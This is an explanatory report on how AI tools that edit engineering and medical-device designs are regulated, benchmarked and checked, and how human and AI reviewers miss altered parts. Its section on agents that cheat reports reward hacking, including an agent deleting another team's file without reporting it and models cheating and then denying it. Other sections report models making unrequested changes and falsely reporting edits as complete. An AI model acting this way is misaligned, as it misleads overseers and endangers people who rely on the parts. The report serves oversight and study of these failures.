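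If investigators suspect that a company skipped a necessary 510(k) or PMA supplement, they need agreement from the FDA's device specialists before listing the omission on the form. The inspection should initially be classified as "official action indicated", which can lead to a warning letter or worse.

Medtech Insight's *Compliance Corner* quotes an FDA official as saying that investigators "often see problems arise when change occurs", with a warning about changes that seem trivial. A plausible reason, given by a columnist for the trade magazine ODT, is that many departments argue over a new product before its launch, but later changes often get less scrutiny.

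### Electronic signatures and audit trails

A device maker that keeps its required quality records electronically generally has to follow Part 11 of the FDA's regulations, which sets out when the agency accepts electronic records and signatures as equivalent to paper ones.

A signed record must show the signer's name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval or authorship. Only one person may use each signature. A signature that doesn't use biometrics must have at least two components, such as a username and a password. Someone who signs several records in one session needs only one component after the first signature, but it must be one that only they can use.

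An AI agent can't approve a design change under Part 11 because it is not an individual. An engineer who gives the agent her password so that it can sign for her breaks the rule.

Part 11 also requires a secure, computer-generated audit trail that records the time whenever operators create, modify or delete records. A change must not hide the earlier information. The trail would therefore preserve the old bracket model and show when the new one replaced it.

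How well an audit trail records an AI edit depends largely on how the company sets it up. Part 11 does not specify whether an AI agent counts as an operator. A company can give the agent its own account, so that the trail shows that the agent made the edit and the engineer approved it. But Part 11 does not require the trail to record the AI model, the engineer's instructions or whom the agent was acting for, so a company could comply fully and still be unable to explain two years later why the fillets shrank.

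The meaning of the signature is also a problem. If the engineer signs as the author, the record is misleading because the agent made the edit. The record is more accurate if she signs for review or approval and the company records the agent's role separately.

The detailed log of the agent's commands may fall outside Part 11. FDA says, for example, that Part 11 does not apply to routine activity logs that an off-the-shelf program saves automatically, if the company doesn't need them as evidence that its software works properly. A company might treat an agent's command log the same way and delete it after a month, even though it could be the only record that the tool set the radius to 1 mm. It would be safer to make the log part of the official design change record.

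The FDA also enforces Part 11 less strictly than the rule's text suggests. Since 2003, it has said that it does not intend to enforce some of the audit-trail requirements, although companies must still meet the record-keeping requirements in its other rules. The same policy relaxes Part 11's requirement to validate computer systems, but the FDA says companies must still validate quality-system software under ISO 13485.

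### Predetermined change control plans

A predetermined change control plan lets a company get permission in advance for certain changes. In 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve such plans, and companies use them mainly for devices that contain AI.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in CT images and expects to retrain it on images from more scanners. In its original submission, it describes the planned changes, how it will make and test them, and what risks they might create. If the FDA authorises this plan, the company can retrain and release the software without a new submission each time, as long as it follows the plan. Medtech Insight reported that around 107 devices had such plans when PathAI, a pathology software company, received authorisation for its plan.

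These plans do little for AI tools that edit designs. A plan authorises particular changes to a particular device, whether a person or an AI tool makes them. The plan for the stroke software would not cover a new bracket in the scanner, even if AI designed the bracket. A company also could not get a plan that let an AI agent make unspecified improvements to the scanner, because the FDA would have no defined changes to assess.

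The 2022 law is not limited to AI, so a company could in principle propose a plan for mechanical changes, such as moving the bolt hole by up to 5 mm. The smaller fillets would still fall outside that plan. The company would still have to validate the AI tool and review, verify, approve and record each change under the quality rule. Careful internal checks become more important because a plan removes the need for a new submission.

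### The FDA's warning about AI-written specifications

In April 2026, the FDA sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small maker of homeopathic drugs in Michigan. According to FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the company had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and master production records. The agency faulted the company for failing to review the documents to make sure they were accurate and complied with the rules, not for using AI to write them.

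Investigators also found that Purolea had distributed drugs without first validating its manufacturing process, a legal requirement. The owner replied that she had not known about it because the AI agent had never told her. The FDA called this overreliance on AI. It said that if Purolea resumed production, an authorised person from the company's quality unit would have to review and clear anything an AI agent produced for this work.

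Investigators also saw insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for harmful microbes. Because of these other problems, the case shows little about how the FDA would treat a well-run company that reviewed AI-written documents carefully but missed an error. *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes a lawyer who said the letter did not mean that the agency was against AI.

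NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) counts this letter as the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI. *When AI Meets CGMP* (2026), by the consultancy ProPharma, says that earlier letters involved products that contain AI, and that this may be one of the first to fault the use of AI in drug manufacturing. None of the four appears to concern an AI tool that edited a medical device's design.

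The letter applied drug rules, but its reasoning would also fit a device maker, which must approve its design changes too. It would apply most easily to a company that let an agent's edits through without review. The scanner case is harder, because an engineer reviewed the change and signed it in good faith. The FDA would have to argue that her review was inadequate because she relied on the tool's summary, but neither ISO 13485 nor the agency's guidance on software assurance explicitly requires her to compare the models.

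The FDA has also acted against companies that don't adequately control who can change records. RAPS's *FDA warns drugmakers for GMP and BIMO violations, records refusal* describes a drug company whose computer systems did not ensure that only authorised staff could change its master production records. This was one of several violations, and the FDA placed all drugs from the site on an import alert in April 2026. The case did not involve AI, but a company that gave an agent unrestricted write access to such records could face the same objection, even if all the agent's edits were correct.

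## Tests of AI models that edit designs

The rules for aircraft and medical devices rely on a company knowing everything that changed in a design, so it matters how often an AI tool makes changes nobody asked for. Several research groups have given AI models an existing design and an instruction, then scored the results. The scores are mostly poor, but the models tested are older than the best available in December 2026.

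### Edits that must leave the rest of the part alone

The most informative of these tests is in *CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026), which gave eight AI models one editing task for each of 300 single parts. For each task, the model received the part in an editable form and an instruction to make one change, preserve everything else, and not redesign or simplify the part.

An edit passes only if the edited part rebuilds as a valid solid, a measurement confirms the requested change, and every property on a hidden list is preserved. The list covers the number of solid bodies, the dimensions that the instruction did not mention, and geometry specific to the part. The score of a valid part is T × r₁ × … × rₙ, where T is 1 if the requested change is present and 0 if it isn't, and r₁ to rₙ are each 1 if the corresponding protected property is preserved and 0 if it isn't. The bracket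 with the moved hole and the smaller fillets would fail only if the fillet radius were on the list.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best, passing 72.3 percent of the tasks (95 percent confidence interval: 67 to 77 percent), and Z.ai's GLM-4.6V did worst, passing 59.3 percent. Even the best AI model failed over a quarter of the tasks, which matters more than the ranking. The ranking means little because only 12 of the 28 pairs of AI models differed by more than chance would explain.

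Singh and colleagues sort the failures into three kinds: the edit produces no usable part, the requested change is missing, or something else changed as well. An engineer notices the first kind at once and will probably notice the second, because she looks for the change she wanted. The third kind is more dangerous because it is easier to miss. The researchers don't report how many of the best AI model's roughly 820 failures (out of 2,400 edits) were of each kind. If only one in ten was of the third kind, the model would have made an unrequested change in about 3 percent of its edits, or about 30 a year at a company that made 1,000 edits a year.

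The test also can't show whether an AI model would have disclosed unrequested changes, because the instructions told it to return only the edited design, with no prose.

### Why joins and cuts cause trouble

For 141 of the parts, the AI model replaced only one number in each, which it chose from a list it received of the numbers in the part's construction history. The number was either a radius in a sketch or an extrusion distance, which is how far the CAD program stretches a flat outline to make a solid.

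When the history consisted of a single independent body, 247 of 248 edits passed. These edits cover only 31 parts, each tried by eight AI models, so they are weaker evidence than edits to 248 different parts would be. When the history joined solids, cut into them or created several bodies, only 40.2 to 45.8 percent of edits passed, depending on the type of history.

The task in both cases was to change one number, but in a part with joins and cuts, other features depend on that number. If the CAD program measures the position of the bracket's bolt hole from the step, then lengthening the wide end also moves the hole. Singh and colleagues attribute the drop to such dependencies. Longer histories also contain more numbers to choose from, so some failures may come from changing the wrong one. Most real parts have a hole or a joined boss, so the lower figures are the better guide to them.

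For the other 159 parts, the AI model returned a complete new version of the program that draws the part, so it could have changed anything. Judging by the overall scores, roughly three quarters of these edits passed, perhaps because the right dimension is easier to find in readable code that names each one.

Each AI model got one attempt, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off or set to the minimum, and could not look at the result and try again, as a commercial agent might. These limits made the tasks harder, but each task asked for only one change, and real change orders often combine several.

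The AI models still found it much easier to edit a part than to create it from a written brief. In 1,071 cases a model passed only the edit, and in 231 it passed only the new part. An AI tool that redraws a part without telling the user, instead of editing it, is therefore more likely to fail.

### Comparing stress as well as shape

Singh and colleagues also ran finite element analyses, but only on the parts that the AI models had created from scratch. The results therefore don't measure how well the models edit designs, though the method would work on an edited part.

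For 164 parts, the researchers gave the AI-made part and the original the same material, supports and loads, divided both into elements in the same way, and computed the stress and deformation of each. In 89 cases the load pulled the part lengthwise, as in the bracket example. In the others, it bent or accelerated the part. For pulled and bent parts, the AI-made part's stress, largest displacement and compliance (how far the part gives under a given load) each had to be between 0.8 and 1.25 times the original's. Its stress and displacement also had to stay under fixed limits.

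Depending on the AI model, 27.0 to 46.3 percent of the comparable cases passed. The analysis program failed in only 5 of 1,809 attempts, but 554 analyses finished with results that broke a limit or disagreed with the original, so a completed stress analysis does not show that the part is right.

The researchers repeated the comparison at other sizes where they could, because companies reuse one CAD model for a whole family of parts. In 22 of 435 matched cases, about 5 percent, the verdict differed from the one at the default size. In one AI-made part, for example, the program tied the base of a cone and the circle of bolt holes to the flange's radius, which nobody had asked for. At the smallest radius, the stress was 3.43 MPa, against 1.15 MPa in the original. A reviewer who analysed only the default size could easily approve such a part.

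Even this comparison might pass the bracket with the smaller fillets. The researchers use the 95th percentile of stress across the part because single points in a mesh can give false peaks. The inner corners are a tiny region, so a 40 percent rise in stress there could leave the 95th percentile almost unchanged. The researchers compare stress concentration directly only for accelerated parts, where they tolerate a difference of up to 50 percent.

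### Edits that experts reject

Measurements can test only what someone thought to list. *neuralCAD-Edit* (Perrett, Bouchard and McCarthy, 2026) used people's ratings instead. The three researchers work at Autodesk, which sells CAD software. They recruited ten designers, each with at least eight years' experience, who made 192 editing requests by typing, talking, pointing and drawing, as they would with a colleague. Another designer and three AI models then carried out the requests, and five experts rated each result from pictures of seven views.

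The experts accepted 78 percent of the other designer's edits, compared with 25 percent of the edits by OpenAI's GPT 5.2, 10 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's and 5 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The human designers were also faster, although the vendors claim time savings.

GPT 5.2 produced a valid CAD model in 99 percent of cases, so almost all of its rejected edits opened normally but were wrong or badly made. When asked to add rotors to a drone, GPT 5.2 and Gemini made the right number of copies but put them in the wrong places, then reported that the edit was complete. Claude stopped trying to edit a gear and wrote a program to draw a new one from scratch.

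Perrett and colleagues also had the AI models rate the edits. Gemini accepted 93 percent of GPT 5.2's edits, nearly four times as many as the experts did. A company that uses one AI model to approve another's work should find this alarming, at least until someone repeats the test with newer models.

The experts' acceptance rates may be too generous, because raters who look at seven pictures would see a misplaced rotor but could well miss a fillet that shrank from 3 mm to 1 mm.

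### Follow-on changes in buildings

Building design offers the clearest test of missed follow-on changes, because the files record how the parts of a building relate. A building information model stores each wall, door and window as an object with a type, properties and links to other objects. Moving a window, for example, means also moving the opening in the wall.

*BIM-Edit* (Nithyanantham, Kujat and colleagues, 2026) contains 324 tasks in which an AI model must create, update or delete something in such a file. Half of the tasks use small scenes, and the rest use realistic houses with an average of about 615 elements and 2,089 relations. The AI model could inspect and edit the file by running code up to 20 times. The researchers then gave one score for the shape and position of the edited elements, one for their types and properties, and one for their relations, and averaged the three.

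The best of seven AI models, Gemini 3.0 Flash, averaged 49.48 out of 100. It scored 68.9 for geometry but 37.8 for relations. A door can have the right size and position but no link to its wall. It would look fine on screen, but it wouldn't move with the wall if someone later moved it.

The average makes the AI models look better than they are because it includes partial credit. No model fully solved more than 11 of the 324 tasks (3.4 percent).

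The score for relations penalises unrequested changes, but the score for types and properties averages over only the elements that should have changed, so damage to any other element does not lower it.

Training may help agents carry an edit through to the elements that depend on it. *Learning to Edit IFC Building Models* (2026) describes agents that learn to do this, using automatic checks as the training signal. The researchers tested the agents on building projects that were not used in training.

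### Faults that wait for the next edit

An AI tool can also leave a part with the correct shape but a missing constraint. Constraints are rules in a CAD sketch, such as "these two lines stay perpendicular" or "this arc keeps the same centre as that circle". If one is missing, the shape can go wrong when someone changes a dimension.

In *HistCAD*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) took parts with their construction histories, removed the sketch constraints, and had a small AI model, trained for the purpose, put constraints back without knowing what edit would follow. A program then changed one dimension in a sketch. The edit counted as a success if the part matched the original before the edit and afterwards had the new dimension, kept the specified relations and other dimensions of that sketch, and rebuilt completely.

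The best version succeeded in 52.4 percent of 500 edits to parts from academic collections and 29.0 percent of 500 edits to industrial parts. Some failures would be hard to notice. When the researchers kept only the constraints that join the ends of lines, parts could reach the requested length and rebuild without an error even though two lines that should have stayed perpendicular had not.

Change control would struggle to catch an AI tool dropping a constraint while editing a bracket, because the old and new shapes can be identical, so a comparison of their faces finds nothing. The fault appears months later, when an engineer changes a length, and the history will show her name beside the edit that exposed it.

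Singh and colleagues found a similar fault in a part that Gemini 3 Flash had created. The part had a setting for the size of its chamfer, a sloped edge, and it passed every check at the default size. But the setting had no effect, and all six sizes the researchers tried produced the same shape.

### High scores for wrong parts

Several research groups score an edit mainly by volume overlap, which is the volume that the edited part and the correct part share, divided by the volume that at least one of them occupies. A perfect match scores 1.

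*LLM4CAD-Editor* (Sun and Sha, 2026) reports an average overlap of 0.935 for edits that change a stated dimension, 0.871 for edits that name a CAD operation, and 0.708 for vague requests such as "make this part stronger". Sun and Sha also check whether the CAD program can read the result and how far the result's commands differ from the correct ones. They use an AI model to judge whether each edit fits the intention, and it judged 82 percent of the vague requests successful.

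A design edit can get a high overlap score and still be wrong, as the bracket shows. Its volume is about 27,400 mm³, and the smaller fillets remove 34 mm³. A tool that moved the hole correctly but shrank both fillets would therefore score about 0.999. A tool that did nothing would score about 0.987, because a 9 mm hole in its old position still mostly overlaps the new one. Both scores are above the 0.935 average, but the first bracket may crack years early and the second doesn't fit its bolt.

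*ReliCAD* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of an editing system that uses GPT-5.5. The system turns the request into a written specification, has a CAD program do the geometry, compares the result with the specification and makes up to three repairs. On 300 mixed edits, it produced a valid part in 99.7 percent of cases, and the overlap score for those valid parts was 0.906. On 100 tasks from another collection, the overlap fell to 0.634, which the researchers attribute largely to vague instructions with more than one right answer. These are good results, but the researchers did not separately test whether the rest of the part stayed the same. The system's check could also miss a change that the specification doesn't mention.

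Other systems look for unrequested changes directly. In *TraceCAD* (2026), an AI model compares pictures of a part before and after a repair and reports any unintended difference. Even if it reports one, the system accepts a repair that raises the visual score by at least five points. *B-repLer* (Liu, Dutt and colleagues, 2025) edits finished shapes that have no construction history. Its AI model regenerates the whole shape and is meant to preserve the areas outside the edit, so a reviewer would have to compare every face with the original.

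| Test | How it checks the requested change | How it checks the rest | Best editing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Measurement | A hidden list of protected properties | 72.3% passed |
| Perrett and colleagues | Experts look at pictures | Whatever the experts notice | 25% accepted |
| Nithyanantham and colleagues | Shape, properties and relations | Partly, through the relations score | 49.48 out of 100; at most 3.4% fully solved |
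| Dong and colleagues | Measurement | Relations and dimensions in the edited sketch | 52.4% academic, 29.0% industrial |
| Sun and Sha | Overlap, commands and an AI judge | Not separately | Overlap of 0.935 for dimension edits |
| Zheng and colleagues | Overlap and other shape measures | Not separately | Overlap of 0.906 |

The results are not comparable with one another, since the parts, the instructions and the definitions of success all differ.

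### How dated the scores are

The OpenAI model tested in CADEngBench and neuralCAD-Edit is GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. The published results don't include GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November 2026, or Google's newer Gemini 4, so the pass rates are best read as a record of what AI models got wrong about a year ago.

There are signs of rapid progress. Zheng and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 create parts through OpenAI's coding agent, without their own checking system, and 98.5 percent were valid. In CADEngBench, the figure for new parts was between 13.3 and 58.0 percent. The newer AI model explains only part of the difference, because the parts and tools were different and the coding agent had worked examples to follow.

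As AI agents improve, the kinds of errors they make may change. *CADWorld* (2026) describes a test from September in which seven then-current agents operated the CAD program FreeCAD through its windows and menus on 200 tasks. The weaker agents often failed to produce a valid file. The stronger ones got further and then failed on the structure or geometry of the part, or on the process. A better agent makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those that reach a change board may be in files that open normally.

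### Agents that cheat

These errors could all be honest mistakes. An agent can also pass a check without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking or cheating. "Cheating" here describes what the agent did and need not imply human-like dishonesty.

The newest figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Gray Swan ran 20 AI models through 25 scenarios built on ordinary tasks and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) also reports 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7, and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest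 rate of any model tested.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) counts tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary as cheating. One of its examples comes close to an unauthorised change. An agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. An agent with write access to a PLM system could similarly delete a released drawing that it mistook for clutter.

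Asking the agent afterwards what it did may not help. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading AI models on cybersecurity tasks, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. This is another reason to take the record of an edit from the CAD program's log rather than from the agent's account.

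Forbidding AI models to cheat does not fully prevent it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 AI models a set of cybersecurity tasks with increasingly strict instructions. The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Four of the models cheated more often when given an instruction against cheating.

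When several agents work on shared records, cheating by one can spread to others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated too. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent of agents still cheated. A PLM system that lets agents read rejected proposals might therefore spread cheating, but hiding the proposals would make it harder for an agent to avoid repeating an honest mistake.

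### Whether these rates apply to design work

None of these percentages predicts how often AI models would cheat in an engineering department, because cheating rates vary widely with the tasks, the models and the counting method. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1 percent of successful runs under ordinary instructions, while earlier audits in the same field had found it in 3.4 percent of successful runs and in 0.3 percent of all logs.

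Cheating also depends on opportunity. An agent that moves a bolt hole has little to gain from cheating, because no automatic score depends on the result. An agent told to reduce a bracket's weight and still pass the stress analysis could pass by making the bracket stronger, or by using mesh elements too large to show the peak stress at the fillets. The rate of cheating on such tasks could be higher or lower than in Gray Swan's scenarios.

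The figures may still be worth taking seriously. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. This seems a good reason to prefer one AI model over another, but it is a poor basis for predicting how many brackets will crack.

Cheating is also hard to tell from error. The chamfer setting that did nothing still passed its first checks, which could happen through cheating or a simple mistake in the program. The difference matters when a company decides how to check, because random sampling will eventually find honest errors wherever they occur, whereas cheating concentrates where checks are weak.

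Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, suggests a way to measure how often AI agents cheat. People and AI judges are both unreliable at spotting cheating, so Efroni plants shortcuts in the tasks and uses a program to detect when an agent takes one. A manufacturer could similarly give its agent a practice part with fillets and an analysis that passes if the fillets are missing, then count how often the agent removes them.

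## Tests of whether checkers notice an altered design

AI tools make enough mistakes that companies depend on whoever checks the tools' edits. One way to test checkers is to secretly alter a design and see whether they notice. Researchers at Virginia Tech did this with engineering students in two studies, first with a machined part and later with a 3D-printed part.

### A hidden void in a printed part

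*Cyber-Physical Security for Additive Manufacturing Systems* (Sturm, 2020) describes the later study, an exercise for 21 students in five groups. They were senior undergraduates and graduate students on a 3D-printing course, and many had interned in industry. Each group designed a tensile specimen, a standard bar that a machine pulls until it breaks. The students checked the design file with an error-checking program, printed the bar, measured it with calipers, broke it and wrote a report.

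The researchers had secretly arranged for every bar to contain a small void fully enclosed in the plastic. Four groups' bars had the void where it would cause early failure, and the fifth group's bar had it elsewhere. The researchers did not warn the students about tampering, to match the training that most operators of such printers get. The university's ethics board had approved the deception, and the researchers explained it to the students afterwards.

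| Step | Groups that noticed something | How they explained it |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the file | 0 of 5 | |
| Watching the printer | 1 of the 2 that stayed for the whole print | A "divot", which they later assumed the printer had filled in |
| Inspecting and measuring the finished bar | 0 of 5 | |
| Breaking the bar | All 4 whose void weakened the bar | A fault in the printer or a property of the material |

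The calipers could not have revealed the void because it did not affect the outside of the bar. Every group measured a thickness within 0.02 mm of the intended 3.20 mm. The standard file check gave no warning because the altered file was still valid, but a more thorough function in the same program would have revealed the void. The standard check would not flag the bracket's smaller fillets either.

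Two of the four groups whose bars broke early didn't see the void in the broken surface and blamed the material, since printed plastic is weaker in some directions than in others. The other two, including the group that had seen the "divot", saw the void and blamed the printer, suggesting, for example, a temporarily clogged nozzle. Nobody suspected that someone had altered the file, and the fifth group reported nothing unusual.

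The wrong diagnosis matters as much as the missed void. A company that blamed the printer might clean the nozzles and print the same file again, producing another bar with a void. Similarly, a manufacturer whose AI tool had shrunk a fillet might respond to the first cracked brackets by changing its aluminium supplier.

The researchers measured the loss of strength on separate nylon bars. A void reduced the average yield load, at which a bar starts to deform permanently, by 14 percent, from 1,085 to 930 newtons. Bars with the void stretched 5.8 percent before breaking, compared with 10.4 percent for bars without it. The void took up only 3.3 mm³ of an 8,440 mm³ bar. Loose powder filled it, so the bar's mass changed by about 2 mg, which is less than the normal variation between prints. Weighing the bar would therefore not reveal the void, but comparing the volumes of the two design models easily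 could.

### A machined part with the wrong dimensions

In the earlier study, the change was on the outside of the part, where students could measure it. Camelio and White, in *Securing Manufacturing Systems*, report that seven student teams each designed a tensile specimen and machined it on a computer-controlled mill. The researchers secretly altered the mill's instructions so that it cut the specimen to the wrong dimensions. Camelio and White put the performance loss at 20 percent, while a poster by Camelio, White and colleagues, *Cyber-Physical System Security for Advanced Manufacturing*, gives 19 percent.

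Three teams noticed nothing, even when a researcher prompted them to use calipers. The other four found something wrong once they had instructions to measure the part. Two of those four blamed a "weird" computer problem, one guessed, without checking, that its own CAD design was at fault, and one had no explanation.

*Cyber-physical vulnerabilities in additive manufacturing systems* (Sturm, Williams and colleagues), the journal version of the void study, says that common inspection techniques could detect the machining change. The three teams that missed it therefore had a suitable tool and either did not use it properly or did not recognise what it showed. Missing this change is less excusable than missing a sealed void. It is closer to missing the bracket's smaller fillets, which anyone can see by opening the new model and looking at the right corner.

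Camelio and White also showed that an intruder could make a measuring machine report plausible but false dimensions. An inspection provides little protection if the same intruder or faulty AI agent can change both the design and the inspection results.

### A propeller that flew at first

In *dr0wned*, Belikovetsky, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2016) put parts into service on a small four-propeller drone, which neither of the two studies above did. They printed propellers from the original design and one from a design they had secretly altered to include internal defects.

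The drone flew normally for more than five minutes with four original propellers. With one altered propeller, it completed three rapid climbs without trouble. The propeller broke during the fourth, 1 minute 43 seconds into the flight, and the drone fell from a considerable height. The crash destroyed the camera and one of the motors.

The researchers say that a simple visual inspection would not reveal the defects, but they did not test this with any inspectors. The altered propeller worked at first, so it would have passed a one-minute test flight. The bracket would also pass a quick strength test. A functional test therefore has to reproduce real service loads for long enough to expose the defects.

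### From students to professional reviewers

The student studies show that competent students can miss a dangerous change, but the samples are too small to show how often. None of the five groups found the void by checking the file or measuring the bar, which is compatible with a true detection rate of up to 45 percent for the two checks combined. Four of the seven machining teams found an anomaly, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 18 to 90 percent.

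Professionals might do better than the students. Belikovetsky and colleagues note that manufacturers of functional printed parts usually finish with non-destructive tests such as ultrasound scans, which might have revealed the void. Professionals also know more about how parts fail. But the students were checking one simple bar that they had designed themselves, while a member of a change board may have to read 20 complicated packages prepared by other people.

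The students also had no change order to review, no description to compare with the file and no older version of the part. Someone had altered their design after they finished it, so the study tested whether they would notice an unauthorised change. Comparing file hashes before and after the transfer would probably have exposed the void. That check would not catch an undeclared edit by an AI tool, and the tool's summary could mislead reviewers.

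### Reviewing with an AI's advice

Several experiments have tested how well people judge AI advice, which is close to what a reviewer does when an AI tool describes its own edit. None had professional engineers review a design change, so the results are only a guide to how people treat AI advice in general.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment with an AI that based its advice on more than one type of data. Participants could follow the advice or override it. They overrode it in 30.5 percent of trials. The advice was correct in about two thirds of those cases (20.8 percent of all trials) and incorrect in the rest (9.7 percent).

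The researchers also tested four ways of presenting the advice. Participants who saw only the overall advice followed correct advice or rejected incorrect advice in 61.8 percent of trials. This rose to 66.9 percent when they also saw explanations and separate advice for each type of data. The richer displays only made people follow the AI more often, which helps when it is usually right. They did not help people tell good advice from bad.

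If the four conditions had equal numbers of trials, these results imply that the AI was right 75 percent of the time and that participants followed about 61 percent of its wrong advice. That rate would be far too high for a change board. The results also suggest that a company shouldn't expect longer, better-explained AI summaries to make reviewers more critical. If a summary omits the fillets but explains well why the bolt hole moved, the explanation could make the whole change look more trustworthy.

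People can be much harder to mislead. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from AI systems. When a team's first answer was right, wrong AI advice changed it in only 1.7 percent of cases, but the rate rose to more than 10 percent when the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer. Agreement from an AI also made teams more resistant to correction. When one AI supported a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt correct advice in 64.5 percent of cases.

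Asking a second AI model to confirm what the first one did is a common precaution, but if both make the same mistake, the reviewer will probably be more confident in it than if she had asked only one. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software engineering students, one student described checking one AI model's answer with another and getting similar answers. Another said that you don't see the problems in a design when the AI has "just done it for you". An engineer who lets an AI tool edit a bracket loses the same chance to notice problems in the design.

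The evidence from mechanical design is mostly anecdotal. In *Transformer-Based Interfaces for Mechanical Assembly Design* (2025), people designed gear trains while an AI model ranked the possible next parts. One participant who knew little about gears decided to trust the AI and take its top suggestion. An experienced gear designer also took the top suggestion, and when the model once rated all the options equally, he became frustrated instead of using his own judgement. The researchers did not plant faulty suggestions, so the study did not measure how many he would have caught.

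*To Use or to Refuse?* (2025) describes a team of engineering design students who bought everything an AI recommended and made significant mistakes as a result. They then began to check its suggestions with experts and real-world tests. So people can learn to be more careful, but this team learned from purchases that went wrong during the project. A reviewer who approves a bracket that cracks after two years learns of the mistake too late to check more carefully during the project.

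A promising alternative is to have people reach their own judgement first. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports, using data from several earlier experiments, that combining independent judgements from people and AI improves accuracy. For a design change, the reviewer could compare the old and new models and list what changed before she opens the AI's summary. Any difference between her list and the AI's would need an explanation. This takes longer, but it would expose the fillets if she had found them, and the AI's list might include something she had missed.

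### AI models and software as checkers

An AI model could also do the checking. To judge such a checker, a company needs to know both its miss rate (the share of bad edits it accepts) and its false alarm rate (the share of good edits it rejects). The miss rate alone is not enough, because a checker that rejects every edit has a miss rate of zero but is useless.

In the Autodesk test, experts accepted 25 percent of GPT 5.2's edits and Gemini accepted 93 percent. If the experts were right, these figures give a rough idea of Gemini's miss rate and false alarm rate. Even if Gemini accepted every edit the experts did, it must also have accepted at least 68 of every 75 they rejected, so its miss rate was at least about 91 percent. Its false alarm rate was at most 28 percent, because it rejected only 7 of every 100 edits and the experts accepted 25.

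That miss rate is very high, but the result may not apply to a newer model or a narrower task. The Autodesk raters judged whether a whole edit was acceptable. Reading a computer-generated list of changed faces and matching each one to the change order should be easier for an AI model. An AI checker also needs access to the CAD model, which an audit agent that reads only the paperwork lacks.

False alarms become a problem when bad changes are rare. Suppose an AI tool makes 1,000 design changes a year, 30 of which include an undeclared edit. An AI checker catches 80 percent of these and wrongly flags 10 percent of the good changes. It will raise 24 correct alarms and 97 false ones, so only about one alarm in five is real. Investigating them all at half an hour each would take about 60 hours a year, which is manageable. The greater danger is that an engineer who has just seen a dozen false alarms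 in a row will dismiss the next alarm without looking.

*Securing Smart Manufacturing* (2025) compares a neural network and two simpler statistical techniques for detecting altered designs and injected commands in the network traffic of a real computer-controlled machine tool. Some methods were highly effective against one kind of attack, while others were useful against more kinds.

Such monitoring could catch an intruder who alters a part's design on its way to the machine. It would probably miss an edit that the company has already released, because the machine would be cutting exactly what the approved file specifies. Sturm argues that 3D printers that monitor themselves have the same limitation, since a printer that found a void would compare it with the altered file and treat it as an intended feature. He recommends better software checks of the model and of the machine's planned path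 as the most efficient first step. He also recommends measurements that are independent of the machine and training for its operators.

### How often one checker misses an error

Safety engineers have estimated human error rates for decades, mainly for nuclear power. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) sets out a well-known method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Analysts break work into small tasks and assign each an error probability, which is the expected number of errors divided by the number of opportunities to make one. They adjust this probability for conditions such as stress. Checking is treated as another task, with its own probability that the checker will fail.

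A later method, SPAR-H, makes the adjustments easy to follow. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for the US nuclear regulator, include its worksheets. For a task that requires diagnosis, the analyst starts with a 1 percent chance of failure and multiplies it by a factor for each condition:

- Extra time multiplies the chance by 0.1, and barely adequate time by 10.
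- High complexity multiplies it by 5.
- Poor displays and controls multiply it by 10, and missing or misleading ones by 50.

A reviewer with barely enough time would therefore miss 10 percent of errors. An AI summary that leaves out the fillets is arguably a misleading display, which would raise her miss rate to 50 percent even if she had enough time.

These factors describe operators diagnosing faults in a nuclear plant, so they are only a rough guide to design review. The starting value of 1 percent looks optimistic, given that three of the seven machining teams missed a change they could have measured. The direction of the adjustments is more credible than the exact numbers.

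Kelly and Boring also list the errors behind 37 events at nuclear plants. The errors include 19 design deficiencies, 8 inadequate engineering evaluations, and 5 problems with testing design changes. All of these got past the plants' own checks. The list can't provide a miss rate, because it leaves out the errors that checkers caught.

### Two reviewers and one summary

A second reviewer can catch errors that the first misses, but the two are rarely fully independent. They may have had the same training, face the same deadline or read the same document. If each missed 10 percent of errors and their misses were unrelated, only 10 percent of 10 percent, or 1 percent, would get past both.

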